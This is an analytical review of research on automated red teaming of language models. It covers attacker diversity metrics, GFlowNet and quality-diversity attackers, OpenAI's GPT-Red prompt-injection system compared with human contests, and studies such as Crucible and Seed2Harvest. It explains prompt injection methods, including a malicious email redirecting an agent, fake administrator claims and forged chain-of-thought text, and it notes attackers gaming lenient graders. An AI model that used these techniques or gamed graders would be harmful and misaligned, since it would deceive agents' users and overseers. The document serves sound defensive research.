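Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested whether attacks lose variety because the defender learns to refuse old ones, leaving fewer that work. The defender was frozen in one run and allowed to learn in another. After 12 updates, ADR was 0.50 with the frozen defender and 0.89 with the learning one. After 24, it was 0.52 and 0.55. The learning defender seems to have delayed the loss of variety, though with one run of each kind, chance could explain some of the early gap.

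In a third run, Tava halved the attacker's learning rate. ADR was still 0.995 after 12 updates and ended at 0.71, but this attacker also learned more slowly. At intermediate success rates, its attacks were less varied than those of the attacker trained at the full learning rate against a learning defender. Slower training therefore preserved variety partly because it delayed success.

The more likely cause is the reward. At all 72 updates in the three earlier runs, including the first, successful attacks were closer together than the full set of attacks. An attack that resembled an earlier success was about 13 percentage points more likely to work than one that resembled an earlier failure. Training that rewards only success therefore pulls the attacker towards a group that is already narrow. Tava presents this only as the explanation that best fits the records, because no run changed the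 reward to test it.

By the end of the run with a learning defender, between 83% and 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and all others 52%. The others became uncommon because GRPO compares each attack with the rest of its group, so training can make a successful attack less likely if others in the group do slightly better. A developer who saw only the final attacks would learn little about the weaknesses that the other attacks exploited.

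### Three measures of variety, and how to fool them

Self-BLEU, which is lower when the wording is more varied, measures how many short word sequences each prompt shares with the others. Mean pairwise embedding distance averages the distance between every two prompts. A cluster count is the number of groups at a chosen distance threshold, like the species count in ToxSearch-S. These three questions show how the measures can disagree:

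1. What year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?
2. What year did Petra Kvitová win her third Wimbledon title?
3. When did the woman who discovered radium collect a Nobel for the third time?

Kvitová, a tennis player, won Wimbledon twice, so all three questions rest on a false premise. Questions 1 and 2 are the most similar pair by wording, because they share the sequences "what year did" and "win her third", while question 3 shares no three-word sequence with either. An embedding model would probably pair questions 1 and 3, which ask the same thing. Suppose it puts them 0.10 apart, with 0.45 between questions 1 and 2 and 0.50 between questions 2 and 3. The mean distance is then 0.35, and there are three clusters at a threshold of 0.05, two at 0.20 and one at 0.60. A reader could not tell from any of these figures that the questions belong to a single failure class.

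Attacks that only paraphrase one another score as varied on Self-BLEU. Tava used a related measure, based on shared three-word sequences, which stayed almost flat while embedding distance fell by about half. The attacks' common four-word opening barely affected this measure because it contains only two three-word sequences. In two attacks of about 50 words each, sharing those sequences raises the overlap by only about 2%.

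Embedding distance has the opposite weakness, since irrelevant text can increase it. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to its prompts, so they penalised length. They also tested an earlier method that rewards novelty, and its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite a seemingly high diversity score. Averaging distances can also hide repetition. A set of two prompts 0.8 apart, each repeated 50 times, has a mean distance of 0.40, the same as 100 different prompts that are all 0.40 apart.

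Counting clusters would reveal that repetition, but the count depends heavily on the clustering threshold, as ToxSearch-S showed, and tends to rise with the number of successful prompts.

### Rewarding variety during training

One remedy is to make variety part of the reward. Beutel and colleagues had the attacker make several attempts in a row and multiplied its reward for success by a score for how much each attempt differed from the earlier ones, so the total was low if either part was low. The version that scored differences in style succeeded 79% of the time, with a diversity of 0.14, compared with 0.02 for an attacker rewarded only for success. However, each attack had an assigned goal, such as eliciting advice on a particular crime, and the multi-attempt attackers met that goal only 3% of the time. They mostly found other ways to elicit unsafe text.

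*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Adding a term for diversity slightly reduced success on familiar requests but improved both variety and success on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, though, including those that had worked best without the term, training collapsed for reasons the researchers could not explain, and the attacker almost never succeeded.

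Quality-diversity red teaming, the 2025 method from Wang and colleagues, rewards the attacker for producing a requested kind of attack. The program picks a risk category and an attack style, and the reward is the product of three scores between 0 and 1: how harmful the response is, how well it fits the category, and how well the prompt fits the style. An attack that scores 0.9 on all three gets a reward of 0.73. If it uses the wrong style and its style score drops to 0.1, the reward falls to 0.08, so repeating a successful style gets a high reward only when the program has picked that style.

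Four attackers divide the 11 styles among them, and every 400 steps the program reassigns the styles according to which ones each attacker produces most. A MAP-Elites archive has a cell for each combination of category and style, where it stores strong prompts that the attackers also train on. This method filled at least 96% of the 154 cells, while a rerun of Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66%.

Rainbow Teaming normally fills its whole grid, but it filled less of it in this rerun, where a judge sorted the prompts into cells instead of relying on the requested labels. The gap suggests that many prompts lacked the requested features, though the rerun may have differed in other ways too.

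As in the earlier maps, a prompt can fill a cell without causing a failure. On Llama 3.1 8B, the QD-score of 102 implies a mean harm score of about 0.69 for the filled cells, so most of them probably held real failures. Wang and colleagues also had a model that was not used in training relabel the styles. The QD-scores fell by 2% to 10%, and the method still scored higher than the two other trained attackers in the comparison. This makes it less likely that the attackers had merely learned one judge's biases, though the harm scores still came from the judge used in training.

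### Stable-GFlowNet and the comparison with Rainbow Teaming

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) changes the training objective so that the attacker does not need a list of categories or styles. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If there were only two possible prompts, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, it would learn to produce them 53% and 47% of the time, whereas an attacker trained only for success would settle on the first.

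The exact probability of a prompt y is R(y)/Z, where R(y) is its reward and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can calculate Z for text, and Kwon and colleagues blame attempts to estimate it for the instability of earlier versions. Their method compares two prompts at a time and minimises

[log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]²

where π is the probability that the attacker writes a prompt. Z cancels out of the comparison. If one prompt has three times the reward of another, the attacker should be three times as likely to write it. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where noise could decide the order, and gives no reward for gibberish. Without some constraint on gibberish, the attackers exploited the judge's scores for nonsense and found no successful attacks.

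The main test used 1,024 prompts from each attacker against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. Each "unique attack" is a cluster of successful prompts, grouped using a fixed similarity threshold.

| Attacker | Success rate | Unique attacks | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% or 3.7% | 33 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
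| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

An attacker trained by standard reinforcement learning succeeded 91.7% of the time but used only 3 unique attacks. The paper gives inconsistent success rates for Rainbow Teaming. The main results list 66.1%, but a separate count lists 38 successes among the 1,024 prompts, or 3.7%, and the rate is described as low in the text. The lower figure is probably right, since the other attackers' rates match their counts. But 3.7% is far below the 92% that Samvelyan and colleagues reported against other targets, so this rerun may be weak evidence about the original system.

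Stable-GFlowNet found four times as many unique attacks as Rainbow Teaming, but Rainbow Teaming looks more varied on the other two measures. The counts are consistent with both results. In one run, Rainbow Teaming's 38 successes fell into 33 clusters, so nearly every one was different. In the corresponding run, Stable-GFlowNet's 976 successes fell into 107 clusters, or about nine per cluster. A developer with a fixed number of prompts would still find more distinct attacks with Stable-GFlowNet. Comparing 38 randomly drawn successes from each attacker would show whose successes vary more.

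Stable-GFlowNet's lead over Rainbow Teaming also depends on the clustering method. It came first under all three methods that Kwon and colleagues tried, but the ratio of its cluster count to Rainbow Teaming's ranged from less than 3 to about 16. The highest ratio, 81 clusters to 5, came from a method that counts only dense groups. That method ignores most isolated prompts, which favours an attacker that repeats itself.

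Kwon and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to counting failure classes. They trained the target to refuse one attacker's prompts and then attacked it with another's. After training on the older GFlowNet's attacks, the target still failed on 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts. After training on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, it failed on only 0.03% of the older GFlowNet's prompts. Stable-GFlowNet therefore exposed weaknesses that the older version did not.

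The same comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less fair. Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 83% of the time against a target trained on Rainbow Teaming's attacks, but when an attacker had few successes, Kwon and colleagues duplicated its prompts until the training set had roughly 900 prompts. If they did this for Rainbow Teaming, the target may have seen only about 38 different attacks. Stable-GFlowNet's own success rate fell from 92.6% to 0.75% after the target trained on its attacks. As with Rainbow Teaming's archives, it is unclear how many mechanisms these attacks involved.

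Neither quality-diversity red teaming nor Stable-GFlowNet shows a new failure class. Wang and colleagues took their risk categories from Llama Guard and nearly all their styles from Rainbow Teaming, so they rewarded their attackers for filling cells that people had already described. Stable-GFlowNet could in principle find a kind of attack that no one had listed, but Kwon and colleagues sorted its successful attacks by Llama Guard's fixed categories and did not compare them with a record of known techniques. Its attacks fell into seven of those categories, compared with five for Rainbow Teaming.

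Stable-GFlowNet's training objective could even make a new class hard to find, because it spreads probability over prompts, and some mechanisms can be worded in many more ways than others. If a familiar mechanism works in a thousand wordings and a new one works in only one, and every wording earns the same reward, a perfectly trained attacker would use the familiar mechanism a thousand times as often.

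## GPT-Red and human attackers on the same scenarios

GPT-Red is an automated attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026. It learns by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and its targets train against each other, so it is not an evolutionary search and has no archive of prompts. It is relevant because OpenAI tested it on scenarios that people had also attacked, which the studies of evolved prompts did not do. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. Much of that gap probably comes from how OpenAI made the comparison. The announcement also reports that an early version found a new class of attack, but people had already used that class in a public contest in spring 2025.

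### Prompt injection and the self-play loop

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions from someone who has no right to give them. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. If the agent obeys, the user misses the deadline. This is an indirect injection, because the attacker reaches the agent through material it reads during its task. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model as a user and tries to override the developer's instructions.

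Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's technical paper on the system, describe a training loop with six steps.

1. The program picks a task, a target and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data.
2. It picks one place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a web page or an email, and lets the attacker edit only that.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the target, sees the result and revises the draft, within a limited number of queries.
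4. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, which earn nothing.
5. The target works on its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves the goal, and the target earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the task.
6. Training adjusts both models, and the loop starts again.

As the targets learn to resist one strategy, that strategy stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. In a smaller trial run, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist a strategy, and recovered as the attacker moved on to new ones. Crude attacks appeared early in training and more complex ones later. GPT-Red itself started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production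 models.

### What the 84% and the 13% measure

The scenarios come from a public contest held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. About 3% of the attempts succeeded.

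OpenAI then ran GPT-Red on its own copy of these scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had trained on different scenarios and goals, so practice on the same problems does not explain the 84%.

The human figure of 13% is harder to interpret. It is too high to be a success rate per attempt, because even the weakest model in the contest failed on only 8.5% of attempts. It also seems too low to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. By that measure, the most resistant model was Claude Opus 4.5, which people broke in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), so the share for GPT-5.1 must have been at least 35%.

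The 13% is probably the share of stored human attacks that worked when OpenAI replayed each one once against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues write that they took a dataset of scenarios with human attacks, removed each attack and had a model write a new one. OpenAI doesn't confirm this interpretation, and the announcement describes both figures only as shares of scenarios.

If this is right, the 13% is weak evidence of how many scenarios people could break. The contest's organisers kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and most of these were attacks on the less robust models, which rarely work on stronger ones. The 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 were far more effective, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the contest, including GPT-5.1. Their success rate on GPT-5.1 was therefore at least three times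 the 13% figure, though they covered only some of the scenarios.

### Tries, feedback and a mixed crowd

Under this interpretation, each human attack got one try, while GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks before submitting one. Retries alone could account for a large gap. If a single attack had a 13% chance of working in every scenario, and tries were independent, 13 tries would give a success rate of 1 − 0.87^13, or 84%. Real scenarios differ in difficulty, so reaching 84% would take more tries, but perhaps not many more.

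OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 support this explanation. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human figure with a single attack and no access to the target. It did much better, without any further training, when Wallace and colleagues let it query the target and revise its attack. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of queries, so its training also helped. In a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stopped making progress on the hard ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

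People in the contest could also revise their attacks. They saw the whole conversation, knew which action they had to cause, and could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. GPT-Red's testing tool can also return verdicts from judge models and the probability that the target assigned to each piece of text. These probabilities can show which of two failed drafts came closer to working, which is hard for a person to tell from two refusals alone. Wallace and colleagues describe this feedback as part of training and do not specify how much of it GPT-Red had in the comparison.

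In another experiment, an attacker that revised one attack over a series of queries succeeded more often than one that spent the same number of queries on independent attempts. A hundred people who make one attempt each and don't share results may therefore find fewer failures than one person who makes a hundred attempts and learns from each.

The contest was also open to anyone, and participants varied widely in skill. They could switch freely among the models, which had random names, so few would have concentrated on GPT-5.1. That model was included only in the second of the two main rounds and received the fewest attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. An average over all participants therefore doesn't show what the most skilled can do. The template that worked in the most scenarios, 21 of 41, presents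 the task as a simulation, and all the attacks that used it came from one participant.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. They broke every model in every scenario. This result shows how many scenarios at least one person in a crowd could break given enough attempts, which the 13% apparently does not measure. It doesn't transfer directly to GPT-5.1, because the targets were older and the crowd had far more attempts.

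A fairer test would give skilled people and GPT-Red the same number of queries and the same feedback in each scenario, then count the scenarios each side broke. Still, an 84% success rate in unfamiliar scenarios is a strong result for one automated attacker and good evidence that GPT-Red reliably finds working attacks. A success rate can't show whether those attacks differ in kind from the ones people write.

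### Familiar attacks and a lenient grader

Most of the attacks that Wallace and colleagues illustrate belong to known classes, such as fake system messages and disguised wording. GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item for resale at that price, and cancel another customer's order. The price change relied on a false claim to be an administrator, one of the oldest techniques in the field, but the damage was real and the developer learned of a weakness that needed fixing.

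Some of the attackers' successes exploited the grader more than the target. In one example, the developer's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this. Self-play, like evolutionary search, rewards attacks that the grader wrongly counts as successes.

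### Attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning

OpenAI's strongest claim to have found a new class of attack concerns attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning. Many models write out private reasoning before they answer or act, and they are supposed to rely on its conclusions. In these attacks, the target reads outside text that resembles this reasoning and acts on it as if it had reached the conclusion itself. OpenAI calls the class novel and reports a success rate of about 95% on GPT-5.1. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues more carefully call it "independently novel" when they found it, and say other researchers discovered it concurrently.

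Those researchers are Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026). They used a language model to write the individual attacks, but people came up with the class of attack. In a longer account of the work, Ye and colleagues say they developed it in late 2025 for a red-teaming contest run by OpenAI, which they won. Weedon (*What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, 2025) reports that the contest had a $500,000 prize pool and asked for previously unidentified vulnerabilities. Another participant, ndurner (*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*), describes Ye and Cui's entry as a favourite among more than 600 submissions.

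The two discoveries could still have been independent. OpenAI doesn't give a date for GPT-Red's discovery, but its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows that the company was already using attackers trained with reinforcement learning in December 2025.

Neither discovery was the first, however. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists text that mimics a model's internal reasoning among the most common strategies in its contest, which took place in March and April 2025 with OpenAI as a sponsor. For the contest that supplied the 13% figure, Dziemian and colleagues sorted people's attempts into 27 strategies. Mimicking internal reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3% over 13,878 uses.

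| When | Who used the class | Name |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2025 | Contestants attacking AI agents | Faux Reasoning |
| Late 2025 | Ye and Cui, in OpenAI's contest | CoT Forgery |
| Late 2025 | Contestants in the contest behind the 13% | Fake Chain of Thought |
| Undated, announced in July 2026 | An early version of GPT-Red | Fake Chain-of-Thought |

People had therefore already described this class by July 2025, in a paper that Wallace and colleagues cite, but under a different name. A literature search for "chain of thought" could easily have missed "faux reasoning". Anyone who claims that a machine found something new needs to compare mechanisms, because names vary between teams.

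It's also hard to show that the machine found this class of attack by itself, because GPT-Red and its predecessors started from language models whose training text may have included descriptions of the attack. Checking the training data for these would help, as would a dated log of when the attack first appeared in training.

The rediscovery is still evidence for automation. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, the self-play loop needs no list of styles. If GPT-Red reached the most effective strategy in a large human contest without being shown it, it might also reach strategies that no person has tried. Researchers could measure this by labelling GPT-Red's attacks with the contest's 27 strategies, reporting how many it found, and examining any attacks that fit none.

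### A tested mechanism, and how wide the class is

This is one of the few failure classes discussed so far whose mechanism has been tested. Ye and colleagues tested it on six OpenAI models, and their attacks succeeded on about 60% of a standard set of 313 harmful requests, compared with 0% to 4% for the plain requests and standard jailbreaks.

They then replaced the plausible arguments in the attacks with absurd ones, which made little difference, with success rates of 63% and 60%. Rewording the attacks so that they made the same argument but no longer resembled the target's reasoning cut the rate from 61% to 10%. The attacks' success therefore depended far more on this resemblance than on the quality of the argument.

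Models receive all their text in one stream, with labels that mark each part as coming from the user, an outside source or the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise these labels from an open model's internal activity. They put the same neutral text under each label, so the classifier could learn only from the difference in labels. When they applied it to the attacks, it rated the imitation reasoning 79% likely, on average, to be the model's own, compared with 68% for the genuine reasoning. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time when this probability was lowest and 90% of the time when it was highest.

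A similar pattern held for ordinary injections, where text on a web page poses as a command from the user. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the model's internal activity for the command looked more like its activity for real user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that both kinds of attack work because models judge where text comes from by how it sounds instead of by its label.

If they are right, imitating the target's reasoning is one form of an older class of attack. Whether to count it separately depends on what fixes it. Training a model on examples of this attack might fix only this form, while a model that reliably tracked the source of its text would resist the whole class. Wallace and colleagues report that resistance to their set of these attacks rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. Ye and colleagues suspect that leading models now resist mainly by distrusting reasoning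 that sounds wrong, which would leave the underlying flaw in place. They infer this from the models' behaviour because they could not apply their classifier to closed models such as GPT-5.6.

### One defender and many

In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow class of attacks, a loss of variety that also affects other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Adding many defenders reduced the problem, especially when they were robust to different kinds of attack.

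The earlier trivia attacker shows why. Against a single target, it did best by asking only false-premise questions, which worked 90% of the time, compared with 80% for trick arithmetic. If there were a second, equally common target that false premises fooled 10% of the time and trick arithmetic 80%, using only false premises would succeed 50% of the time overall and using only trick arithmetic 80%. An attacker that kept both kinds of question and probed to identify the target before choosing between them would succeed 85% of the time.

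Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which they take as a sign that the attacker had tailored its strategies to each defender. This is reasonable evidence of some variety, but two attacks with the same mechanism may also fail to transfer because their wording differs. Wallace and colleagues don't count mechanisms, and they base their claim that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse on reading examples.

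Training against many defenders encourages the attacker to learn different attacks only where the defenders fail in different ways. If they all share a weakness, one attack can still earn a high reward against all of them. The contest suggests that such weaknesses exist, since the simulation template worked on nine models from several companies.

### Human attacks replayed on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then replayed the contest's human attacks on the new model. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The grader counted one attack as a success, but a human reviewer found that this was a grading error. If training on GPT-Red's attacks produced this resistance, it would suggest that those attacks cover the weaknesses people had exploited.

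The result is only partial evidence for this. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in much more than its exposure to GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues do not report results for a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. If the 13% is a replay rate, GPT-5.1 had also already resisted most of the human attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 at a high level of reasoning, whereas the contest had switched reasoning off for most models, and reasoning alone may help a model resist attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found that stored attacks worked 35% of the time on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it.

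The selection of attacks may also matter. The contest's organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and offered to run tests on the full set. If OpenAI used only the attacks it had received, the replay left out the 44 that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the attacks most likely to work on a strong model.

The largest limitation is that people wrote the human attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. If OpenAI replayed all 2,679 and none worked, the true success rate for similar attacks is probably below about 0.1%, but this bound doesn't apply to attacks that people would write after seeing GPT-5.6 respond. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 afresh in the same contest scenarios, it succeeded just under 4% of the time. Fresh attacks also did better than stored ones against Rainbow Teaming's retrained target.

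A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them on GPT-Red's attacks, and have skilled people attack both. If people found far fewer ways to break the model trained on GPT-Red's attacks, those attacks would have covered much of what people can find. The human attacks that still worked on that model would show what GPT-Red had missed.

Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, and that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it did not consider. Missed scenarios are likely because people chose every scenario, along with the harmful goal and the place where the attack could go, and GPT-Red supplied only the text. GPT-Red also had less training on attacks that use images or build up over several turns. If a person noticed that an agent trusted a source nobody had thought to test, that weakness would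 fall outside all 41 scenarios, and neither the 84% nor the 13% would reflect it.

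## Crucible and Seed2Harvest, on what people contribute

In the GPT-Red experiments, people chose the scenarios and harmful goals, and the machine wrote the attacks. Crucible and Seed2Harvest divide the work differently. Crucible is a public website where people attack language models by typing prompts or running programs, so its logs can be used to compare the two methods. In Seed2Harvest, people wrote test prompts for image generators, and language models expanded them into a much larger set. Automation was associated with a higher success rate in Crucible and produced far more prompts in Seed2Harvest, but neither result shows that machines found a kind of failure that people had missed.

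### Automated and manual attacks in Crucible

The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible as a series of set challenges. In a typical one, the attacker tries to extract a secret string, called a flag, that the model has been instructed not to reveal. Others involve making the model produce an exact phrase or misuse a database. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. The website can verify a solution exactly, so these results don't depend on a fallible judge.

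Only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. In the main results, each user's work on one challenge counts as a single case.

| Approach | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Purely automated | 160 | 76.9% |
| Hybrid | 187 | 63.1% |

In a hybrid case, the user had both manual and automated sessions on the same challenge. The 69.5% includes these cases, so some of the successes attributed to automation may be challenges that people solved by hand. Even in the purely automated cases, somebody had to set up the program. The study therefore compares people who used a tool with people who didn't, and provides little evidence about what a machine would find alone.

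Users automated only 5.2% of cases. Those who did could write or adapt a program and were probably more skilled and persistent than the average visitor, so they might have done better even by hand. Comparing the same person's results with and without automation would control for much of this difference.

Mulla and colleagues suspect that people turn to automation on harder challenges, where it helps more, and that this inflates its advantage. But the choice of challenges does not seem to explain the overall gap. Manual users' success rates on each challenge imply that they would have solved about 48% of cases if they had tried the challenges in the same proportions as users who automated, which is almost exactly the share they did solve. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although many had only a few automated cases.

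A more likely explanation, besides skill, is the number of attempts. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts with automation and 8 without, so many people who failed by hand may have stopped early. They describe these averages as per session, but the figures add up to the total of 214,271 only if they are per case. Automated cases would then account for about three-quarters of all attempts.

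Some of this difference also comes from how the sessions were labelled. The researchers had to infer who used a program, and they began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and most of those with 10 or fewer as manual. They then trained a classifier, which relied most on the number of requests, and had two language models review the sessions it flagged as suspicious. Someone who typed three prompts and gave up would therefore normally count as a manual failure, and someone who typed hundreds could be mislabelled as automated.

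### Where manual work was faster

When people solved a challenge by hand, their median time was 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for cases with automation. Mulla and colleagues call this 5.2 times faster, although these medians give a ratio of nearly 8. They warn that the comparison favours manual work, because people don't write programs for challenges they can solve in 90 seconds.

Whether manual work or automation appears faster can also depend on the choice of average. On one flag challenge, the median solving time was 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with automation, but the mean was 321 hours by hand and 0.6 hours with automation. Times were measured from a user's first attempt to the solution, including any breaks, so a few people who came back weeks later could account for the high manual mean.

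In one of the paper's examples, a person obtained a flag on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a game. In another, an automated session on a different challenge succeeded on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small variations that a person would probably have lacked the patience to try. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people should look for promising ideas and programs should then vary them systematically.

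This is plausible, but hybrid cases succeeded less often than purely automated ones. The hybrid group probably contains many cases where manual work had already failed, because someone who solves a challenge by hand has no reason to start a program. The lower success rate therefore doesn't show that combining the approaches is a mistake.

Set challenges also measure how well attackers solve problems that somebody has designed. The designers specify the secret and the conditions for success with particular weaknesses in mind. A user could still invent a new class of attack, but it would add no more to the success rate than an attack that hundreds of others had used. Most of the targets were older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

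### Skill, cost and the number of tries

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that human attackers range from beginners to experts, and that automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts than humans but aren't necessarily less efficient in other ways. Both problems apply to Crucible, whose averages include the 41% of users who never solved a challenge.

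Counting attempts can reverse the result. Automation solved a larger share of cases, but on the averages above it took about 680 attempts per solved challenge, while manual work took about 17. If an automated attempt costs a tenth of a cent and a manual one takes 30 seconds, each solved challenge costs 68 cents with automation and takes eight and a half minutes by hand. Automation looks cheaper on these assumptions, but they leave out the time needed to write the program. A developer with many models to test could spread that time over all of them.

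Dreadnode has since developed AI agents for red teaming, but Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that nobody has formally compared them with expert human operators.

### Human-proposed and machine-proposed attacks

AutoRedTeamer allows a more controlled comparison, because the same system can run with different libraries of attacks. One agent reads research papers and adds attacks to the library, and another chooses among them for each harmful request. On 240 requests to Llama 3.1 70B, the system succeeded 75% of the time with only human-proposed attacks, 78% with only machine-proposed attacks and 82% with both. The text of the *AutoRedTeamer* preprint gives 86% for the full system, but 82% is probably right because the main results table also gives 82%.

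The libraries differ less than their labels suggest. One of the four "human" attacks is PAIR, which is automated. Several of the eight attacks the agent added came from published research, including the mutations from Rainbow Teaming, though others were new, such as attacks based on logic puzzles and obscure cultural references. The test therefore mostly compares two sets of ideas that people had already published.

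The agent's lead is also small (187 successes to 180) and could easily be due to chance. Its library was twice as large as the human one, and the agent revised attacks that did poorly on a sample from the same benchmark. The combined library succeeded on about 17 more requests than the human one, which is better evidence that the agent's additions were useful.

If the combined system succeeded on every request that either library could break alone, both libraries could break the same 71% of requests. But one request can fail through several mechanisms, so this overlap doesn't show that the libraries exploit the same ones. Researchers could look for new failure classes by testing only the attacks that the agent invented and comparing their mechanisms with those of known techniques.

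### How Seed2Harvest expands human prompts

Seed2Harvest comes from researchers at Harvard, Google DeepMind and other institutions. Its human prompts came from *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an online contest to find harmless-looking prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. For example, a prompt might mention prayers on a Friday without naming a religion, and the generator might show only Muslims. A filter that checks prompts for offensive words would not flag this one.

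Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, describe the process in four steps.

1. Choose 1,000 human prompts as seeds, with 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence.
2. Give each seed to four language models with one of seven attack strategies, and ask each model for five variants. Repeat this for every strategy.
3. For each seed and strategy, group the 20 variants by embedding and keep four that differ from one another.
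4. Send the final prompts to five image generators and score the pictures with three classifiers.

The seven strategies also came from people, as the researchers identified them by studying how contestants explained their attacks. They include using vague wording, using coded language, describing objects that look like something harmful, and substituting one place or demographic group for another. The process should have yielded 28,000 prompts, but the language models refused some requests, which left 27,650. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, while collecting the original prompts had taken months.

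### Success and variety before and after expansion

The table compares the seeds with three machine-written sets. Each percentage is the share of images that a classifier flagged. NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion filter check for nudity and other sexual content, while Q16 checks for inappropriate images more generally.

| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 | Locations named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
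| Human seeds | 41% | 15% | 18% | 58 |
| Machine, with seeds only | 40% | 3% | 17% | 186 |
| Machine, with strategies only | 51% | 2% | 12% | 130 |
| Machine, with both | 31% | 36% | 12% | 535 |

Quaye and colleagues describe the expanded set as about as successful as the human prompts, and the average rate over the three classifiers was similar, at 26% compared with 25%. But the average held up only because the Stable Diffusion filter flagged more than twice as many pictures as before. The rates for the other two classifiers fell by a quarter or more.

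That filter may be unreliable here. Its sensitive concepts are all sexual, yet it flagged 41% of the pictures from expanded bias prompts and 40% of those from expanded sexual prompts. Some of the bias prompts may have produced sexualised stereotypes, but such similar rates suggest that many of the flags were false alarms.

The comparison also puts the machine at a disadvantage, because the human results use pictures that contestants submitted because they considered them harmful, while the machine results use one new picture per prompt from each generator. Every picture in the human set was a failure by the contestants' standard, but no classifier flagged more than 41% of them. The classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how many such failures remain in the expanded set.

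The gain in variety is clearer, though smaller than the location counts suggest. The number of locations rose from 58 to 535, but the expanded set has nearly 28 times as many prompts. Quaye and colleagues also report that Shannon entropy, which accounts for how evenly the prompts are spread over locations, rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits. This is equivalent to an increase from about 39 equally common locations to about 179. Language models given no seeds named 130 locations in 1,050 prompts, so they don't need human examples to mention more places than people do.

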